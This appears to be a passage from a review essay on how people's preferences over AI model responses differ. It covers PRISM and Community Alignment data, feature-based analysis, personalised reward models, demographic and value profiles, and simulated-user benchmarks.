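In 40 cases, two or more people rated exactly the same response to the same prompt. Their highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. When a model answered "yes" to the question about God, one person gave it 71 and two gave it 17. Kirk and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that people's preferences differ even when the prompt and response are fixed.

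But the gaps are about as large as chance would produce. If two people each placed the slider at random, their scores would differ by 33 points on average, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores would grow with more raters. For the group sizes in these 40 cases, random scores would give an average gap of about 42. With so few cases, the observed average of 35.4 is barely distinguishable from that.

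Kirk and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which one participant had received the same response at least twice. Those scores differed by an average of 5.8 points and a median of 1, which suggests that people were far more consistent with themselves than with each other. However, nearly all the duplicates came from two closely related models answering the same prompt, so the participant could see that they were identical. The small differences therefore show how precisely people can set a slider, but give little evidence of whether they would give the same score on another day. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeated judgements and found much larger swings.

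Another problem is that greetings are common. Eight people gave "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores between 21 and 100, and it is hard to see what difference in values or circumstances would explain that range. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such content gives people no basis for a preference, yet the task requires them to rate it anyway. Different scores also don't imply different choices, since someone who gives the greeting 21 and someone who gives it 100 might both prefer it to every alternative. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a person scores harshly or belongs to a community that all the models serve badly.

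### How to find what the responses differ in

In these analyses, researchers decide in advance which features to count. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that extracts the features from the responses themselves. They distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference about emoji is measurable if some responses in a dataset contain emoji and the responses they are compared with do not. It is expressed only if the emoji help predict which response people choose. If no response in the dataset uses emoji, the data can't show whether anybody likes them.

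The first step finds the measurable preferences. A language model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's describes how the two differ, but in numbers a person can't interpret. Movva and colleagues then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features. It can use an average of only four features per pair, which pushes each feature to represent a specific difference that recurs across the dataset. The training data for this step doesn't include which response people chose.

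Next, GPT-5 names each feature by reading five pairs in which the feature is strong and describing what distinguishes the responses, for example that one uses emoji. A smaller model then applies this description to 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's numerical values. About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the names are rough labels.

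The last step finds the expressed preferences by predicting people's choices from each feature:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × difference in the feature + γ × difference in word count)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice between two responses of equal length, and α allows for any general tendency to choose A. Controlling for length keeps features from looking popular just because they are common in long answers, but the results then don't measure how much people disagree over length itself.

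Movva and colleagues checked the features against reasons that annotators had written for 5,000 choices in Community Alignment. In 60% of cases, at least one of the features active in the pair matched the annotator's reason, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The method therefore captures much of what people say they care about. But the researchers removed all prompts that were not in English and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the results cover subjective English conversations in which accuracy matters less than usual.

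### One instruction, two kinds of response

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including PRISM and Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues reused PRISM's wording to ask people to talk to the model about something that was important to them or represented their values, but the candidate responses came from a different process.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
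|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603, in five countries |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts | Each participant's own | Participants' own, plus a shared set |
| Prompts with at least ten annotators | None by design | 2,582 |
| Source of responses | 21 models answering independently | One model, mostly asked for diverse values |
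| What responses differ in | Tone, style and refusal | Content and values |

In PRISM, the responses differ in whether and how they engage with the subject. On abortion or religion, one response might give substantial information while another declines to discuss the matter. With length held constant, responses that refused to express a personal opinion on a controversial topic won 14 percentage points less often, and responses that asserted a definite opinion won 8 points less often. Responses with a neutral, formal tone won 9 points more often. Participants seem to have wanted answers that engaged with the subject without taking a side.

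Few of these differences would let a participant express a moral position. Choosing a response that discusses abortion over one that declines to doesn't show whether the participant thinks abortion is wrong. Many of PRISM's prompts involve contested values, but the responses mostly differ in how they handle contested topics, and people who disagree about abortion may still prefer the same way of handling it.

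Responses in Community Alignment have a more consistent style and differ more in substance. They may offer practical steps or advice on one's state of mind, take an optimistic or critical view, or recommend a luxury option or a cheap one. Offering practical steps raised a response's win rate by 17 points, and an optimistic framing raised it by 12.

In the largest effect among the examples that Movva and colleagues highlight, responses that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often than others. These responses may simply have been unhelpful. When a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the losing response told them to put sustainability first and consider renting or buying second-hand. When a beginner asked for help to build a website, it told them to consider the environmental impact of being online. People who care deeply about the environment could reject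 both, and three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. It would therefore be easy to misread the result as indifference to the environment. A measurable difference in the values that responses express does not guarantee that people's choices between them express their own values.

### Where annotators differ most

An average effect hides disagreement, so Movva and colleagues also estimated how much each feature's effect varies between annotators in Community Alignment. They replaced the single β with one for each annotator, drawn from a bell curve whose spread measures how much people differ. Fradkin and colleagues did the same with Arena votes, but most Community Alignment annotators made dozens of choices under a recorded identity, which makes differences between people easier to observe.

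The table lists the five features with the largest spreads. An average of −0.37 means that when two responses are otherwise evenly matched, having more of that feature by a typical amount (one standard deviation) lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 41%. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators have a taste about lists opposite to the average annotator's. The other shares in the last column come from the formula used for the Arena tastes.

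| Feature of the response | Average taste | Spread | Opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafts in free prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

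The most divisive feature by far is format, specifically whether a response uses paragraphs or lists, even though the researchers designed the dataset to bring out differences in values and the method had already removed the effect of length. Because every feature has the same variance here, each feature's contribution to disagreement is the square of its spread. That contribution is 0.18 for paragraphs against lists and about 0.05 for each of the others.

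Values do play some part, though. Preferences about sustainability and spiritual reflections varied with annotators' political orientation, as we would expect if they expressed values, while preferences about lists varied with age, gender and education. Most of the 31 features in the analysis were about content, and many small differences over content could together exceed the one large difference over lists. Movva and colleagues report the spread for only ten features, so we can't work out the total.

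They then tested whether an annotator's taste for lists, the most divisive feature in the dataset, could improve predictions. They started with a model of average tastes, adjusted only the weight on lists using one to sixteen of each annotator's conversations, and predicted that person's choices in other conversations. The gain grew with the number of conversations and reached 1.1% in AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.50. People's taste for lists evidently carries over from one conversation to another, which would not happen if they were clicking carelessly. But the gain is small, so even this feature decides few choices. Chen and colleagues also found a small gain when they added personal information to predictions of PRISM ratings.

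### Asking one model for different values

Community Alignment's responses differ in content because Zhang, Milli and colleagues changed how they generated them. Developers usually draw each candidate response independently, with some randomness in word choice, so the candidates vary in wording but often express the same values. When the researchers sent GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of its independent replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Someone who thought the user should get back to work could not have shown that by choosing among them.

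The alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this by instructing the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four together, it can make each one different from the others. GPT-4o now offered one reply that treated procrastination as a sign of needing a break, one that proposed talking through the task, one that suggested working for just five minutes, and one that defended slowing down for its own sake.

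To measure the effect, they used the everyday prompts from their five-country survey and counted how often a set of four responses included at least one that expressed a given value. On average across models, traditional values appeared in 15% of sets with independent sampling and 60% with negatively correlated sampling. For survival values, the figure rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction had mentioned neither value.

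They also tested whether a model could learn a preference for particular values from each kind of data. They prepared three sets of responses to the opening prompts from PRISM: four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four negatively correlated answers from Llama. GPT-4o always picked the response that best expressed a target value, such as traditional values, and they trained Llama models on those choices by several methods. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model and judged which better expressed the target value. If it favored the trained model 50% of the time, training had no effect.

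The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

| Target value | Independent answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
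| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues summarise the improvement from fine-tuning as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, but the rates with negatively correlated answers range from 55% to 96% across all their fine-tuning runs. They are lowest for secular-rational values, which the original models already tended to express. As the first two columns show, using 21 models instead of one made little difference, so the variety of tone and refusals in PRISM did not bring much variety in these values.

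The preferences in this experiment came from GPT-4o, not from people. It played a person who cared about only one value, and the same judge evaluated the results. On 120 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 86% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 78% of the time for survival against self-expression. They argue that the judge's errors don't undermine the comparison, because the question is whether a model can learn the judge's own preferences from each set of responses. That is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion. The experiment shows that negatively correlated sampling makes a preference for these values measurable, but not how many people have such a preference or how much it would matter compared with accuracy, length and format in a real choice.

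### Whether the sampling builds in what it finds

One objection is that researchers who ask for responses with diverse values will find disagreement about values. This is correct about the amount of disagreement. Suppose that each set covering traditional values contains exactly one traditional response. Two responses drawn at random from that set will differ on this feature half the time. With the coverage figures above, 7.5% of pairs would differ on it under independent sampling and 30% under negatively correlated sampling. A feature contributes to disagreement in proportion to the share of pairs that differ on it, so disagreement over traditional values would quadruple even if people's beliefs stayed the same.

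So the share of disagreement that concerns values in Community Alignment can't be read as the share among users of ordinary assistants. But independent sampling has the opposite bias. If every candidate response is secular, religious and secular users may choose the same one because there is no religious alternative. Ordinary responses are the right material for studying why people disagree about the responses assistants give now, but responses like those in Community Alignment are needed to study what people would choose if assistants offered a wider range.

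The objection is weaker on the question of whether people care about the values in the responses. The instruction determines which preferences can be measured, but not which ones people express. If annotators had been indifferent to those values, the features would not have affected their choices, and the effects would not have varied with politics. Some features did matter little. For example, making an answer depend on the user's own preferences and circumstances changed the win rate by only about one point. Format divided annotators most, even though varying it was not part of the instruction.

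A harder problem is how the model interprets "diverse values". It may produce a value irrelevant to the request, as with the sustainable outfits, and then a choice about relevance will look like a choice about values. It may also omit values that matter to the annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the method is weaker than their evidence against independent sampling, because they tested the method only on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

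The narrow range of subjects in the shared prompts is another limitation. These prompts are the best part of the dataset for studying diverging preferences, because at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. But Llama wrote them, and the researchers had told it to avoid politics, health and human rights, among other subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then, as in PRISM, there was usually nobody else's judgement to compare with theirs. Community Alignment can therefore show how people disagree about a travel itinerary when the options reflect different values, but it provides much less evidence of how they would disagree about abortion.

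## Whether demographic and value profiles predict a user's preferences

If values decide which responses people prefer, knowing a person's values should help predict their choices. Knowing their age, gender or country might help too, because values differ between groups. Researchers have tested both ideas on real people's choices, usually by giving a reward model information about each person and checking whether its predictions improve.

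### Adding a person to a reward model

An ordinary reward model's score, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the response y. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, assume instead that each user has a reward function of their own. A personalised model tries to approximate it with a score r(x, y, u), where u is information about the user:

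P(user u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with u added. If u shows that someone rates everything generously, both scores rise equally and the prediction stays the same. But if it shows that they dislike lists, the prediction changes when only one response has a list.

The information can take four forms:

- demographic traits, such as age, gender, education and country (using these is called sociodemographic conditioning)
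- stated values, meaning what people write about their principles or about how an AI should behave
- a persona, which a language model writes after reading the person's past choices
- the past choices themselves, each with its prompt and both responses.

A developer can put any of these into the model's prompt as text. A developer can also train a separate set of numbers for each user, which the model receives as input along with the prompt.

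### How much a persona adds

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested P-GenRM, a reward model that relies on personas. It uses some of a user's past choices to describe what the user seems to want in the current conversation, turns that description into weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. The baseline was an ordinary reward model trained on many users' pooled choices. The table shows how often each model predicted the response a person preferred, with standard errors over five runs.

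| Test data and model size | Ordinary reward model | P-GenRM | Gain in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 8 billion parameters | 63.3% ± 0.6 | 65.3% ± 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.7 |
| PRISM, 70 billion | 63.4% ± 0.8 | 66.2% ± 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 to 4.9 |
| Arena, 8 billion | 67.2% ± 2.1 | 72.7% ± 1.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 to 10.9 |
| Arena, 70 billion | 71.1% ± 1.7 | 73.4% ± 1.7 | 2.3 | −2.5 to 7.1 |

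The ranges treat the runs as independent, and with only five runs per model they should be a little wider. The gain of two or three points on PRISM is probably real, but the Arena results are too uncertain to say much about the size of the gain there. The baseline looks solid, since *PEBS* (2026) reports that an ordinary reward model predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 PRISM participants who were not in its training data. We should not expect any model to approach 100%, because people are not fully consistent.

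P-GenRM's gain may not all come from information about the user. The model also generates written reasoning before it scores, and it had extra training on difficult cases. Averaging over 16 sets of criteria for the same user raised its accuracy on PRISM from 65.3% to 66.7%, and adding scores based on eight similar users raised it to 68.1%. Some of that improvement probably comes from reducing random variation in the model's output. When the researchers used only the similar users' criteria, accuracy fell to 57.7%. So P-GenRM does depend on the user's own history, but a model trained to rely on a profile is less accurate with the wrong profile than an ordinary model is without a profile.

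Personal information should also help more on these test pairs than in ordinary use, because of how Ryan and colleagues selected them. They built the benchmark from users with at least five recorded choices, kept prompts that GPT-4o-mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and kept only pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly. This may be one reason why Chen and colleagues, who used a simpler model and nearly all of PRISM's opening prompts, gained only 0.13 points from personal information.

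### Four kinds of information compared

Two research teams gave an LLM judge different kinds of information about PRISM participants and asked it to predict their choices. Ryan and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B on their benchmark. In the P-GenRM study, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 on a 15% sample of PRISM.

| Information about the participant | Llama 3.3 70B | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 62.4% |
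| Demographic traits | 53.9% | 63.3% |
| Own description of their values | not tested | 63.2% |
| Importance ratings for qualities such as factuality | not tested | 63.6% |
| Own statement of how an AI should behave | not tested | 64.2% |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 53.8% | 64.0% |
| Past choices themselves | 57.8% | not tested |

With Llama, only the past choices clearly helped (the 95% intervals are about ±1.3 points). Demographics raised the accuracy of a much smaller Llama model from 51.7% to 55.0%, but that test also used a differently worded prompt.

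Every kind of information improved o3's predictions a little. A general description of someone's values, such as "I value honesty and integrity above all", was about as useful as their demographics. A statement of what they wanted from an AI was about twice as useful, and combining it with the persona and the importance ratings brought accuracy to 66.2%. The study reports no error bars for these figures, so differences of half a percentage point may be due to chance.

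A participant's past choices may help the Llama judge mostly by showing what people like in general, such as longer answers, rather than what that participant likes. An ordinary reward model of the same size, which had learned the general preferences of PRISM's participants, reached 63.5% on the benchmark, well above the judge's score even with past choices. Showing the judge a different participant's choices would test this explanation.

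The personas seem to have the same weakness. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona matched what the participant had said they wanted from an AI. It rated 56% of the personas written by the largest model as strong matches, but also 46–47% when personas and participants were paired at random. Most of what the personas contained would therefore have fitted many other people. On PRISM, adding the personas to an ordinary reward model raised or lowered its accuracy by about a point or less, which is within the margin of error.

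Stated priorities may predict little because researchers measure the wrong thing in the responses. Participants had rated how important various qualities were to them, and Chen and colleagues chose a text feature to represent each quality, such as varied vocabulary for creativity. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably reward the matching feature more. But they gave higher scores to answers from models that other participants had found strong on that quality. This effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality. So people who say they want creativity seem to reward it, but a typical difference in priority went with a difference of only about one point on the hundred-point scale.

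### When people judge answers written for them

Predicting old choices is only an indirect test of personalisation. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back in September 2025, and 530 of them compared answers from four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model. The second was trained further on all participants' pooled ratings. The third had the same kind of training but also used a set of numbers learned from each participant's own ratings. The fourth had a written profile of the participant in its prompt.

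| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on pooled and individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Written profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on the pooled data, which required no knowledge of the individual. When people chose one of the two trained versions, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time.

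Answers were less popular when the model received a written profile than when it received none. Versions that received only demographics were rated 52 out of 100 on average, and versions that received a fuller summary of the person's preferences were rated 59. But the versions with profiles also wrote the shortest answers, and Kirk and colleagues attribute most of the drop in ratings to that. A profile can contain useful information even if giving it to a model doesn't improve the answers.

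The pooled version may also have been partly personalised. Kirk and colleagues point out that people who prefer different things often ask about different things. A model trained on pooled ratings can learn what people who ask for a prayer tend to like, and then serve a religious user well without a profile. The small advantage of individual training therefore shows how much it added to what a model could already infer from the prompt, not how much users differ.

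### What demographics explain

Demographics also explained little in an earlier study, *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024), which examined ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity or politeness. Demographics, together with any recorded attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6% of the variance in ratings. The same kinds of information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, so they can predict well when opinions differ strongly between groups.

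*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn from examples how people's demographics relate to their ratings. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated tweets, emails, Reddit comments or chatbot conversations, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education. Demographics improved the predictions for raters whose other ratings were in the training data, but made almost no difference for new raters.

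A detailed demographic profile can improve predictions by identifying an individual rater. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, a model can learn how strictly she rates without learning anything about Hispanic women in general. Demographics helped most for raters with a unique combination of traits, and gave no consistent benefit for raters who shared theirs with many others. For raters already in the training data, an arbitrary ID number worked better than demographics. When a study trains and tests a model on the same people, the model's accuracy may therefore come from recognising individuals rather than from learning how groups differ.

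Models that rely on what they already associate with a group can do worse than models given no profile. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on three of those five datasets. Without a profile, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. In the instruction-tuned models, adding a profile had little effect on average, but it moved predictions towards majority groups' ratings and away from minority groups' ratings, even when the profile named the minority group.

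A profile can also hide disagreement within a group. In one example, four women rated a Reddit comment about abortion-related laws. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. Given the profile of a woman, Llama 70B assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Four people are too few to represent women in general, but the profile could not distinguish these four from one another.

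Demographic groups can differ in their ratings even when adding demographics to a model's prompt doesn't improve its predictions. On one task in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), age was the most useful trait for a simple classifier trained on the ratings, but adding age to the prompt of the language model Gemma lowered its agreement with people from a κ of 0.25 to 0.15. The ratings contained a pattern related to age that Gemma's built-in associations didn't match.

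### A real group difference can hardly help

Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people judge the same pair of responses, and 55% of the older group prefer response A, compared with 45% of the younger group. With samples this large, such a gap would almost never arise by chance. If we don't know anyone's age, we would guess a person's preference correctly 50% of the time. If we know their ages, the best we can do is guess A for every older person and B for every younger one, which is right 55% of the time.

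Age explains 1% of the variation in these choices. If choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Two people would agree 50.5% of the time if they were in the same age group and 49.5% if they were not.

Knowing users' ages might not improve predictions if most people in both age groups prefer the same response. Suppose the groups are the same size, and 65% of the older group and 55% of the younger group prefer A. Our best guess would be A for everybody, and we would be right 60% of the time whether or not we knew their ages. The difference could still matter to a developer choosing a default for thousands of older users, since ten more in every hundred would prefer A than among younger users.

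The largest demographic study of AI preferences is *HUMAINE*, a project by the research recruitment company Prolific. In it, 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two of 28 models side by side and chose the better one. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) found that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came second among British people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

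Ranks can make small differences in preference look large. If the 28 models' average win rates were evenly spaced between 35% and 65%, neighbouring models would be 1.1 percentage points apart, and a change of three points would move a model almost three places. The actual spacing was uneven, but Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Age may therefore affect which models people prefer and still be a weak predictor of what any one person will choose.

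This study also does not show that political values matter less than age, because most pairs of responses probably gave Democrats and Republicans little to disagree about. Participants chose their own topics, and 72% of conversations were requests for information, often about health, sport, technology or cooking. In 65% of comparisons, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety.

### Weak prediction does not rule out values

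Demographics can predict preferences badly even when values fully determine them, because demographics may be only weakly related to those values. Suppose that in the first example everyone who thinks religion belongs in advice about grief chooses response A, and everyone else chooses B. If 55% of older people and 45% of younger people hold that view, age correctly predicts only 55% of choices, while knowing each person's view would predict all of them.

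Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried to describe values more directly. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro read some of a person's past ratings and write a "value profile", a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, then learned to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. For comparison, the researchers trained versions that received demographics, the past ratings themselves, or nothing about the person. They measured the value of each kind of information as

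information = average of [log P(actual rating, given the item and u) − log P(actual rating, given the item)]

This measure improves when the predicted probabilities become more accurate, even if the most likely answer stays the same, as in the example where most people in every age group preferred A.

Past ratings contained the most information in the larger datasets, and the value profiles preserved over 70% of it. Demographics added little except in a survey of Americans' political opinions, where they were more useful than the value profiles. When Sorensen and colleagues clustered people by value profile, one cluster in the political survey consisted almost entirely of conservatives, although the profiles had not included anyone's politics. But in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, members of every demographic group were spread across the clusters. People's sensitivity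 to toxic language was predictable in DICES, but not from their demographics.

These results show that demographics miss much of what makes people's judgements predictable, but they don't show that the missing part consists of values. A value profile describes whatever pattern the model finds in the ratings. "High tolerance for offensive language" could describe a belief about free speech or a habit of using the lenient end of the scale. In PRISM, one cluster appreciated simplicity and another nuanced and comprehensive answers, which seems more like a difference in style than in values, though the results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

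The personas that Ryan and colleagues inferred from Arena choices were also mostly about presentation and general quality. The largest clusters were for analytical depth (93 personas) and structured information (82), while the cluster for social and environmental concerns had only 8.

### Strong prediction does not establish values

Even if age predicted 80% of choices, differences in values would be only one possible explanation. Older and younger people may like different formats, and Movva and colleagues found that preferences for lists in the Community Alignment dataset varied with age, gender and education. Groups also differ in expertise. A model trained mostly on nurses' and programmers' choices might predict that nurses prefer technical answers about drugs, but this preference would reflect their medical knowledge rather than their values.

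Groups may also seem to differ only because they write different prompts, as in the example of men asking about aliens more often in PRISM. Holding the prompt fixed rules this out. The text-rating studies by Hu and Collier, Orlikowski and colleagues, and Occhipinti and colleagues do so by comparing different people's ratings of the same text. The political survey and DICES in the study by Sorensen and colleagues also hold the prompt fixed. But in most of this research, people rated single texts or answered survey questions rather than choosing between two AI responses. Participants in PRISM, Arena and HUMAINE did choose between responses, but they wrote their own prompts. As a result, the studies closest to ordinary use of an assistant are the least able to separate differences between people from differences between their prompts.

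A convincing test of values would need fixed prompts, responses that differ in values but not in style, and a measure of each person's values that doesn't depend on their choices. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, comes close. Its 121 participants first completed a standard 21-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then used eight fixed dilemmas between opposing values, such as benevolence and achievement. For each dilemma, they combined two recommendations with two justifications, so a reply could give the advice a person wanted for reasons the person didn't share. They kept a reply only if annotators could identify its intended recommendation and value at least 85% of the time.

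If questionnaire scores predicted which of these replies people preferred, the prompts could not explain the result, and nobody could have picked the values afterwards to fit the choices. The design could also show whether people care about the advice itself or the reasons given for it. One reader might accept any reply that lets the elderly mother in the example stay at home, while another might reject that advice if its only justification were the cost of a care home.

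## What persona-based benchmarks measure

Recruiting people, measuring their values and writing responses to suit the test is slow and expensive, so many researchers simulate the users instead. In a persona-based benchmark, each user is a written description or a scoring formula, and a model determines which response that user would prefer. Researchers then test how well a reward model or an assistant adapts to each user. Such a benchmark can include hundreds of users and hundreds of thousands of preferences, but the users can disagree only in ways that the designers, or the models they relied on, built in.

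### Three ways to create a user

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines users by three pairs of opposite instructions. A user wants an answer that a schoolchild could follow or one that only a PhD student in the field would understand, a brief answer or an exhaustive one, and a friendly, funny answer or an unfriendly one. Choosing one instruction from each pair gives eight kinds of user. In place of human annotators, GPT-4 received one instruction at a time and picked the response that fit it better. The model that wrote the responses also received these instructions, so the responses differ on the same features as the users' preferences.

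The P-SOUPS dataset guarantees that its simulated users disagree about reading level, length and tone. The users have no moral or political views, and no circumstances beyond those that reading level implies. Half of them want unfriendly answers, which few real people probably want.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, used reward models as stand-in users. They collected answers from eight leading models of the time to 10,402 open-ended prompts, and scored every answer with ten public reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1:

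user's score for a response = w₁ × score from reward model 1 + … + w₁₀ × score from reward model 10

The researchers drew each user's weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. At α = 0.05, the value they used for most experiments, the squares of a user's weights add up to 0.70 on average. A user's largest weight is always at least as large as that sum, so on average at least 70% of the weight falls on a single reward model. Most simulated users therefore closely match one of the ten reward models.

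The ten reward models score answers differently because their training data and underlying models differ, whereas people may disagree for other reasons. When Zollo and colleagues analysed 1,000 simulated users, most liked educational answers and disliked very formal ones, though to differing degrees, and they had no shared preference about length or lists. The researchers hoped that the answers would also vary in political viewpoint and culture, but the experiment with PRISM's original responses showed that independent answers from different models may not vary much in values.

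To compare the simulated users with real people, Zollo and colleagues had them answer questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys. The simulated population scored 0.839 for representativeness, where 1 means its answers were distributed exactly like the public's. Even users answering at random would score 0.80 on a yes-or-no question that divides the public 70–30, because their answers would split 50–50. The simulated users also matched conservatives (0.817) almost as well as liberals (0.833), so the score hardly distinguishes between groups that often disagree.

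*PERSONA* (2024) describes its simulated users by their personal traits instead of their tastes. Census tables give totals for each trait but little information about which traits occur together, so the researchers started from individual records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They had GPT-4 write the final open-ended profiles. The users' traits closely match those of the US population, but the survey respondents never said which AI responses they liked. Zollo and colleagues note that evaluation with such personas often means prompting GPT-4 to select the response the described person would prefer. The simulated users' preferences can then differ in any way that GPT-4 associates with their descriptions, whether or not the preferences of real people with those traits differ in that way.

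Making a persona more lifelike can increase this dependence on the model. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) sorts personas into tiers. These start with a few census traits, move through measurable details such as income and subjective ones such as political affiliation, and end with free-form descriptions. A language model supplies more of the content at each step. Researchers also often leave it unclear whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies and found that 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 35% explicitly discussed representativeness.

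Simulating users from written descriptions may also produce too little disagreement among them. Zollo and colleagues gave a reward model 500 personas and had it choose among the eight answers for each persona. One answer won a majority of the personas' votes on roughly 90% of prompts, compared with about half of prompts for the weighted users. They present the weighted users' greater disagreement as an advantage of their method, but it is one only if real users disagree that much, and neither set of simulated users can show whether they do.

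### How much simulated users disagree

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM with choices by real people, the five most prolific annotators of TL;DR, a dataset in which annotators choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The paper treats each of the six P-SOUPS instructions as a user, and does the same with eight of the PersonalLLM reward models.

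| Dataset | Users | Items with any disagreement | Items where at least 30% dissent | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 instructions | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The figure for P-SOUPS follows from its design. If six users form three pairs, and the two users in each pair always want opposite things, every item splits the six three to three, and any majority label is an arbitrary way of breaking the tie.

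The gap between 87% and 49% is harder to interpret because a larger group is more likely to contain a dissenter. Suppose each summary annotator independently sided with the majority 87.4% of the time. All five would then agree on 51% of items (0.874⁵), leaving 49% with a disagreement, which matches the observed rate. Eight such annotators would all agree on only 34%, so the disagreement rate would rise to 66% without any change in tastes.

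Most of the disagreement in PersonalLLM also comes from one user, a reward model that agreed with the majority on only 33% of items. It therefore dissented on the other 67%, which is over three quarters of all the items with any disagreement. On the stricter measure, where at least 30% of users dissent, the human annotators disagreed more often than the reward models did (27% against 16%). PersonalLLM therefore represents a fairly united population with one unusual member, while P-SOUPS represents an evenly divided one. The five annotators are not a good standard for users of AI assistants either, because they compared two summaries of a stranger's post, a task where values and personal circumstances are unlikely to matter much.

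Simulated users also never contradict themselves. The same instruction or weights will favour the same response every time, apart from any randomness in the model that applies them, whereas people asked twice often change their choice. This matters for what Dong and colleagues call the room for personalisation:

room = how consistent a user is − how well one pooled model predicts that user

We can estimate the pooled model's accuracy by how often individual users agree with the majority. P-SOUPS users do so about 55% of the time, and because they are perfectly consistent, personalization could add up to 45 points. The summary annotators agree with the majority about 84% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9, which would limit the gain for these annotators to about 6 points.

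Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, while nearly all the methods performed about equally well on TL;DR. On PRISM, which records real people's choices, the gains were two or three points at best, closer to the TL;DR result. A large gain on P-SOUPS shows that a method can separate users who always want opposite things, but not that users of an assistant would notice the personalisation.

### Varying values and style separately

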